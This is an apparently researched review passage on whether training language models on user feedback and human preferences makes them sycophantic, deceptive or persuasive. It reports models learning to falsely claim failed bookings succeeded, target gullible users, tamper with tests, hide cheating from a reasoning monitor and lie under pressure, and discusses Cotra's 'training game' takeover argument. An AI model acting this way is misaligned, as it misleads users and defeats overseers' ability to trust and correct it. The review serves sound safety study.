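A thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas most preference training uses comparisons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used a method that learns from single ratings. They collected a model's conversations with simulated users, trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new model. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. The same model simulated most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the rest.

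One of their four settings resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to continue as if it had never tried to book anything.

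In a therapy-like setting, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it. It also learned to endorse extreme political opinions. In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues accept that this setting is unrealistic, because users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the assistant highly. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The team found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

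Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible. The susceptible users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rated harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else normal advice. This still happened when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

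The other 98% of users offer little protection because training can treat each prompt separately, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis. This only requires some clue about which kind of user is present.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, even when all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback. When only 2% did, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

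The defences had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder for a filter to recognise.

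Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for users, and quite often it also described manipulating or deceiving them for their own benefit. That looks more like deception in the strict sense than anything in the shopping experiment, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer.

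The experiment used simulated users, partly because using real ones would have been expensive and might have been unethical. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward harmful answers. The results are good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they cannot show how many real users would behave this way or how often they would press the button.

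### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a milder form of selection. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each area had 1,024 training items, and the model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose one of the two messages. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

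Training made the messages only slightly more popular. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. El and Zou report that this came with a 188.6% increase in disinformation, but the increase started from a low rate. GPT-4o checked each message against the source material and flagged these shares:

| Problem | Qwen, before → after text feedback | Llama, before → after text feedback |
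|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The researchers also found more populist language and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour, though a message can have either fault without misleading anyone.

Some of these changes could easily be due to chance. The sales test used 1,024 products, so the increase for Llama amounts to about three extra misleading pitches. El and Zou ran the automatic check three times with consistent results, which shows that the checker is stable but doesn't show that another set of products would give the same answer. The increase in Qwen's flagged social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is less likely to be due to chance. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular while disinformation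 fell by more than a quarter.

The audience's choices may not explain all of Qwen's increase. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share with a given fault. If 1.7% of posts contain disinformation, at most about 3.3% of the chosen posts can, even if the audience always picks the false one. But the trained model produced disinformation in 4.0% of its posts without text feedback and 4.8% with it. Random variation may account for some of the difference. Training may also have encouraged specific details, which gave the model more opportunities for error. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths from a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80.

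People judged only one comparison, between Llama's sales pitches before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so its success with the simulated audience carried over to people. The result doesn't show that people liked being misled, because GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches as misleading. Even if all the flagged pitches had won, they would explain only a small part of the advantage.

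### Training on real users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used real user approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart reaction to a reply, and they do so for only about 0.1% of replies. The team used a million examples to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart.

They combined the reward model for hearts with two others, one for safety and one for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' choices. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying the weight on hearts. In a live A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, each model answered at least a million prompts.

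| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The models' tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the models also learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed nonsense.

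This is the clearest direct evidence that training for users' approval can conflict with annotators' judgement. The conflict may be minor, because hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall, and putting more weight on one goal leaves less room to improve on another. The results also concern tone and helpfulness rather than truth. The reward model for hearts seemed poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so it would have offered little protection against pleasing falsehoods, but this doesn't show that users preferred them.

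### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI decided by 27 April that this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

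OpenAI gave a fairly detailed explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had acknowledged focusing too much on short-term feedback.

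Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked the testers to check specifically for sycophancy. The model generally did well on the company's automatic tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' impressions and launched the update.

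The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the new training rewards. If users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, training will make the model more flattering and its test results will improve. The expert testers provided a more independent check. OpenAI later promised to give testers' impressions more weight, to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

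This is important evidence because it comes from a widely used product and OpenAI was admitting a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs data while keeping the other changes. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes worsened the effects. The behaviour it described was mostly excessive support, which can mislead people about their own judgement, and it gave no figures for factual errors.

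Not all users approved of the update. Their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days before it acted. People may like a flattering reply at first and later tire of the flattery, or notice it only after several conversations. A small test that mostly records immediate reactions could miss this.

### Llama 4 on a voting leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental chat variant of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena but released a different version to the public. The variant's leaderboard position was therefore not a reliable guide to how people would rate the version they could download.

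The variant was one of many that Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 that the company tested privately on the site before the Llama 4 release. A few developers could test several models this way and withdraw the scores they did not want to publish. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers.

Such selection raises the published score even if all the models are equally good. Suppose 27 models are equally strong and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the models differ in style, selection will also favour the style that voters like best.

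Developers can also adapt a model to the site's users more directly. The same paper estimates that even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena can produce relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

This evidence shows that Meta had a strong incentive to please a particular group of voters and an easy way to select for answers that did. It does not show that the Llama 4 variant gave more misleading answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters often favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, which gives some reason for concern, but they did not study this variant.

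### Paid annotators and users

Hearts, thumbs and leaderboard votes come from users rather than paid annotators. A developer normally asks annotators to judge quality, gives them guidelines and can check their work. Annotators often judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers to their own and can reward whatever pleases them. Users also choose whether to give feedback, so a small and unusual minority may supply much of it.

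Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn weaknesses that annotators share but cannot adapt to a particular person. But a user's messages and conversation history may reveal what that user wants to hear. This difference between annotators and users largely disappears when annotators converse with the model themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

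Users also have some advantages as judges. They know what they meant by a question, and they may find out whether the advice worked. A programmer can give a thumbs-down to code that crashes, while an annotator may never have run it. But many products collect ratings at the end of a conversation, before the user has had time to find out.

The evidence that training on approval makes models more eager to please is stronger for users' approval than for paid annotators'. In Meta's live test, training on users' reactions changed a model's tone and lowered its helpfulness score, and OpenAI's account is consistent with this. The evidence that training on users' approval makes false claims more common is much weaker, because the largest effects come from simulated users who either could not check the answers or were designed to be exploitable.

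Training on paid annotators' judgements has had mixed results. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. Claude 2 became more sycophantic on some measures, but its reward model was trained only partly on human judgements. Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they were trained on flawed rewards.

Studies of finished models, such as Yang and colleagues' comparisons, do not show a consistent increase either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared publicly available models before and after preference tuning and found no significant rise in dishonest answers.

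## Whether larger models mislead their raters more often

Most training experiments so far used models of one or two sizes, so they cannot show what happens as models become more capable. A more capable model might mislead its raters more often, because it could work out what they believe and find answers that score well without being right. But it might also mislead them less often, because it would be right more often and have less to gain from misleading them.

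### The two predictions

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading people with helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well for persuasion, because one can try many messages and keep the ones that change people's minds, but it works poorly for helping people find the truth, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning widens this gap by searching through far more strategies than a person could try. Christiano expects developers to cope for a while by spotting failures and improving their measures, until the systems become too complex for people to judge.

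Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, applies a similar argument to a single model. In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a model on human feedback across many tasks until it can do scientific research. The model would probably understand its raters' psychology at least as well as the company's engineers do. When a rater is wrong about something the model has right, an honest answer predictably earns less reward than the answer the rater believes. Training would therefore favour "playing the training game", or making behaviour look as good as possible and ignoring the developers' intentions when they conflict with reward.

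More careful raters would improve the model's everyday behaviour, but Cotra argues that the model would then gain by misleading them. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as doing whatever scores highest, and only if training included no case where the model could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, emphasise situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. A model with enough of it could behave well most of the time and exploit its raters' blind spots only where it expected nobody to notice. Penalties could then make matters worse by teaching it which kinds of misbehaviour people detect. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their test questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. But a model can know these facts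 without using them to choose its answers.

These arguments concern deception in the strict sense, and they rest on assumptions that may not hold. Cotra assumes that the company makes only basic efforts at safety, to explore what would follow rather than to make a forecast. The argument also depends on training finding the highest-scoring strategy even if an honest one is simpler to learn. Cotra is not persuaded by the objection that training might settle on the simpler strategy, but the matter is hard to resolve by argument. Christiano, discussing the related worry that training might produce systems that seek influence, points out that training changes a model gradually, so the model might reach roughly the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

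The more hopeful prediction follows from the mathematics of amplification, because a model that is already confident of the truth gives few misleading answers for preference training to make more common. The experiment on misconceptions also supports this prediction, since raters usually preferred a well-explained correction to a skilful falsehood.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when the model knows the truth and the rater does not. In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains the model in the 1400s, and the model discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun. Explaining this clearly might not earn the model much reward. Today's raters are presumably easier to persuade than the Church on most questions.

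Some invented numbers show how the predictions could both be partly right. Let *k* be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. Suppose a misleading answer would score higher than the best honest one on a share *a* of the questions it knows and a share *b* of the rest. Then

share of questions where misleading pays = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *b*

With *a* = 10% and *b* = 60%, increasing the model's knowledge by raising *k* from 50% to 90% cuts this share from 35% to 15%. With *b* unchanged, the gain disappears only if *a* rises to about 32%, which could happen if the model now answers questions whose explanations its raters cannot follow.

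### Early results on sycophancy

Perez and colleagues (2022) provided some of the first evidence that sycophancy increases with model size. According to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, this trend appeared in Anthropic's internal models, up to 52 billion parameters. RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

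Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models on three sets of questions from Perez and colleagues, covering philosophy, politics and research on language processing. Each prompt described the user's views and asked the model to choose an answer. The models agreed with the user 19.8% more at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and a further 10.0% more at 540 billion, the largest size. When the prompt left out the user's views, the models had no particular tendency to choose the answers that matched them.

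This is good evidence that larger models of that period agreed more with opinions, but weak evidence about human preference judgements. The basic PaLM models had learned to predict text and received no preference training, so raters' choices cannot explain why agreement increased with size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and is also not preference training, raised agreement by a further 26.0% in the smallest model.

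These questions also had no correct answers. A model that repeats a user's political opinion may be flattering the user without necessarily giving them a false belief. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's views. A small model that cannot tell which option a conservative would choose can agree with a conservative user only by chance.

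The researchers therefore added a test with a clear right answer. They asked the instruction-tuned models whether they agreed with 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, all of the models tended to switch and agree too, even the larger ones, which knew the arithmetic better.

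A short round of extra training largely removed this fault in the larger models. The researchers turned existing classification tasks into true and false claims, attached a random user's opinion to each, and trained the models to answer correctly whatever the user thought. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards, the larger models almost always rejected the false sums, even when the user endorsed them. On the opinion questions, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%.

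The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to judge whether the training claims were true, which the method required. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when they left in claims that it could not judge, and almost perfectly when they removed them. Here greater capability made the fault easier to correct but had not prevented it.

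In a footnote, Wei and colleagues add that ChatGPT and Bard showed little sycophancy in preliminary tests, possibly because of their additional training or standing instructions. Sharma and colleagues used different tests and found plenty of sycophancy in five assistants from the same year, so generalising from one test to sycophancy as a whole is risky.

The early findings still influence how researchers describe the problem. Shapira and colleagues cite them, along with a 2025 study, to support the claim that sycophancy tends to rise with scale. But their mathematical definition of sycophancy counts only agreement with false beliefs, which the opinion questions do not measure.

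### Larger networks with the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied capability more generally. They trained systems to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin and play an Atari game, all in simulation. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these four tasks and compared each with the true goal. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

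In one traffic task, the true goal included keeping average journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars on the slip road. This let the many cars already on the motorway drive faster, which raised the average speed, but the average journey time also rose because some cars never got on.

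Performance on the true goal fell as networks grew under five of the nine rewards. In four of the five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the larger networks switched to a different strategy, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Comparing the flawed reward with the true goal beforehand might not have revealed the problem either, since the two usually had a strong positive correlation.

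Size made no such difference under the other four rewards. In the Atari game, for example, one reward encouraged keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks kept the plane alive much longer, passed more checkpoints and earned more points in the real game.

The Atari results also show why the definition of "more capable" matters. Larger networks did not do worse when the reward put too little weight on smooth flying. But when Pan and colleagues trained a system for longer under a reward with the same kind of fault, its true performance improved at first and then declined. In the traffic simulation, giving a system finer control over its cars lowered true performance without changing the number of parameters.

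These experiments provide causal evidence that larger networks can exploit a bad reward more effectively. But they involved no language models or human raters, and the researchers deliberately wrote the flaws into the rewards. Flaws in human judgement may be harder to exploit than flaws in a fixed formula, especially if raters change their minds once they notice a trick.

### The sizes of the model and its reward model

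Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the question in a setting closer to preference training. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Over-optimisation begins when the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

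For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The formula measures the score relative to its starting value. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

*d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

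At about 2.7 times this distance, the whole gain has disappeared. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout.

Gao and colleagues briefly tested whether larger language models pass the peak sooner, comparing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, presumably because it started with better answers. Both models peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost identical gaps between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger one to over-optimise substantially faster. They found similar results with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

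This counts against the idea that a larger model automatically finds more faults in its reward. But the models covered only a fivefold range in size, from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters. Pan and colleagues used a much wider range, and an abrupt change could occur at sizes not tested here.

Making the reward model larger reduced over-optimisation. A developer who enlarges both models may therefore see less reward hacking, even if the larger language model is better at finding faults in the reward model. However, the gold model's scores are a weak substitute for true quality. Any misleading answer that the gold model scored highly would have counted as good, so the experiment could not detect weaknesses that the gold model shared with people.

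A similar pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) fitted the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, as did models that could move only a little from their starting point. Larger models therefore behaved better in this respect. However, correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

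Preference training can increase in at least two ways, which can have opposite effects. Collecting more comparisons should make the reward model better at predicting what raters prefer, though it would not remove a bias that raters share. Further optimisation gives the language model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the two separately and notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a clear law for its effect.

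### Sudden changes in behaviour

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why training might change a model's behaviour abruptly. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.00, a persuasive false one scores 0.99, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then always gives the honest answer. If a small change in the reward raises the false answer's score to 1.01, the best policy always gives the false one. Xu proves that such jumps can occur when several answers are tied, or nearly tied, for the highest score.

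Xu also proves that rewarding a model for keeping some randomness in its choices removes the jumps. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same effect in the formula for optimal training. Adding 0.02 to an answer's score multiplies its odds by only 1.1 at β = 5, but by about 22,000 at β = 500. The cliff is therefore a serious concern mainly when optimisation is very strong compared with the penalty.

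Xu interprets Wen and colleagues' results as a jump from a faithful style of answering to a persuasive one. The theory allows for such a jump, but Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from before and after training, which cannot show whether the change was sudden. The theory also concerns small changes in the reward, whereas Pan and colleagues kept each reward fixed and changed the network. Greater capability could cause a similar jump by making a new strategy available, but Xu's theorem does not predict the model size at which this would happen.

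Two OpenAI experiments that Xu discusses bear more directly on the predictions about penalties. Researchers trained a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%. A model trained with a stricter grader that penalised tampering did not cheat.

In the follow-up, the researchers instead penalised a model when an automatic monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it sometimes still cheated, and its reasoning no longer revealed this, so the monitor almost never caught it. This is close to what Ngo and colleagues expected penalties to do. However, the rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to evade a monitor,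 but not whether human raters would have the same effect.

### Answering instead of declining

Larger models can also mislead people more often simply because they answer more questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024, *Nature*) compared successive models from several families. Earlier, smaller models often avoided questions they could not answer. Later models, which were larger and were trained more to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often missed the errors.

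A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines the other 40%. A larger one answers 70% correctly, gets 25% wrong and declines 5%. The larger model is wrong in 26% of the answers it gives, compared with 33% for the small one, but users receive more wrong answers overall because it declines fewer questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

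Preference training is a plausible cause, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores more than anything else. But the later models in the *Nature* study differed from the earlier ones in both size and training, so the overall trend cannot show how much each contributed.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) studied what happens when a weak model supervises a stronger one. It looked for cases in which the strong model behaved well on matters the weak model understood but badly on matters the weak model did not. Such behaviour became more common as the gap in ability grew, and using a model of intermediate ability between the two reduced it somewhat. This supports the view that the gap between a model and its supervisor matters more than the model's absolute ability. However, the supervisors were models, and people may have different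 blind spots.

Ren and colleagues (2025) measured lying under pressure in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked a model questions in neutral circumstances to find out what it took to be true. They then gave it a reason to claim something else, and counted a lie when it contradicted its earlier answer. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

This result makes it less likely that knowledge alone will make models honest. It does not show that raters taught them to lie, because the pressure to lie came from the situations in the prompts and the models differed in much more than computing power. Shkolnikov's objection also applies, because an answer given in one context may not reveal what the model represents in another.

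### Reasoning models

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. This reasoning might help a model detect a user's error, or it might help the model produce a better justification for agreeing with the error. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same companies.

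Each model classified 200 hotel reviews as genuine or invented. Half were genuine. The user then contradicted the model's answer, whatever it was, and asked it to reconsider. The final column below is the number of correct answers the model abandoned, divided by the number it gave in a separate test without pressure.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Right without pressure | Right answer abandoned, share of all trials | As a share of right answers |
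|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |

On average, the reasoning models abandoned a right answer in 17.3% of trials, compared with 21.5% for the other models. Jittham found that this difference was not statistically significant. The gap is wider as a share of right answers, with the reasoning models abandoning about 27% and the others about 39%, because the reasoning models had more right answers to begin with.

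Jittham concludes that more capable models yield more to pressure, but the results do not support this as a general claim. In the OpenAI pair, o3 abandoned correct answers in a larger share of all trials than GPT-4.1 did, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for o3's higher accuracy. In the other two pairs, the reasoning model yielded less. Pressure also made both groups more likely to call reviews genuine, by almost the same amount (11.3 and 11.0 percentage points).

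The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Jittham reports an average rise of 12.8 points in that tendency, but the figures for individual models average 11.2. More seriously, the models abandoned right answers in about 19% of trials and corrected wrong ones in about 6%. With only two possible answers, those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. Different first answers in the two tests could explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all.

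Even with reliable figures, the comparison would not isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, differ in both product line and generation. All six models are also well behind the current frontier, as Jittham acknowledges. The study still suggests that reasoning is not a complete defence, since every reasoning model abandoned a substantial number of correct answers when a user merely disagreed.

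### Separating size from training

The trends differ partly because some studies changed only the number of parameters, while others compared models that also differed in training, age or developer.

| What changed | Main result | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, PaLM from 8 to 540 billion (Wei and colleagues) | More agreement with users' opinions | No preference training, and no correct answers |
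| Parameters, simulated control tasks (Pan and colleagues) | Worse true performance under five of nine rewards | No language models or raters |
| Parameters, from 1.2 to 6 billion (Gao and colleagues) | No faster over-optimisation | A model stood in for people |
| Size and training together (Zhou and colleagues) | Fewer refusals and more wrong answers | The two changed together |
| Reasoning (Jittham) | Slightly fewer right answers abandoned | Models differed in other ways, and the figures conflict |
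| Targeted training against sycophancy (Wei and colleagues) | Less agreement, with near-perfect results on false sums in larger models | Failed on false sums in the smallest model |

The clearest increase with parameter count alone is in how often older models agree with users' opinions. Reliance on length fell as models grew, and targeted training reversed much of the sycophancy that Wei and colleagues had measured. More capable models are usually more accurate, but neither the false sums nor the tests of lying under pressure suggest that they are automatically more honest.

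Training can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its size, as it did in the Meta chatbots trained on heart reactions. If two generations of models were trained differently, the resulting difference in behaviour could easily look like an effect of capability.

To measure how capability affects misleading answers, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model family on the same human comparisons, stopping each one at the same distance from its starting model. They would also need to measure how often each model misled people before this training. If they enlarged the reward model too, they would have to test the effect of that change separately, because a better reward model could hide the effect of a more capable language model.

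## Whether more capable models convince people of falsehoods more easily

How often a model misleads people depends on how often it gives false answers and how often people believe them. The trends in sycophancy and over-optimisation mostly concern how often models give false answers. A more capable model might give fewer but argue for them more convincingly.

Researchers have usually studied this question by telling models to persuade people. These experiments measure how convincing a model can be when it argues for a position, but preference training affects what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to persuade anyone. A model that is very persuasive when instructed may still be honest the rest of the time.

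### Size, training and political opinions

The largest set of experiments deals with political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

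To separate the effect of size from that of training, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same chat training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the original model added about 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.3 points and was consistent with no effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

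The team also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This is best-of-N selection with belief change in place of approval. It added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama 3.1 models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

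Larger models are therefore more persuasive when their training is the same, but differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. The result concerns political opinions, where neither side is simply false, so it does not show that size helps models argue for falsehoods more than for truths.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

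A version of GPT-4o with web search graded 466,769 claims, and its grades agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups were generally less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the persuasion reward model to choose replies lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

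The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. In these conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction had only a small effect on accuracy. Across the experiments, though, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that models persuade people by making more claims, and that their accuracy falls as they do so.

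Size again had a more favourable effect when training was the same, with the larger open models being both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold among companies' own models. In one experiment the fact-checking model rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims as inaccurate, about the same as for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The rate for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower.

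### Against debaters and canvassers

More recent models can be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

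The human experts included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters got to choose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

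| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, points above control | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers used only AI conversations from the same experiment. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Coached debaters made more claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

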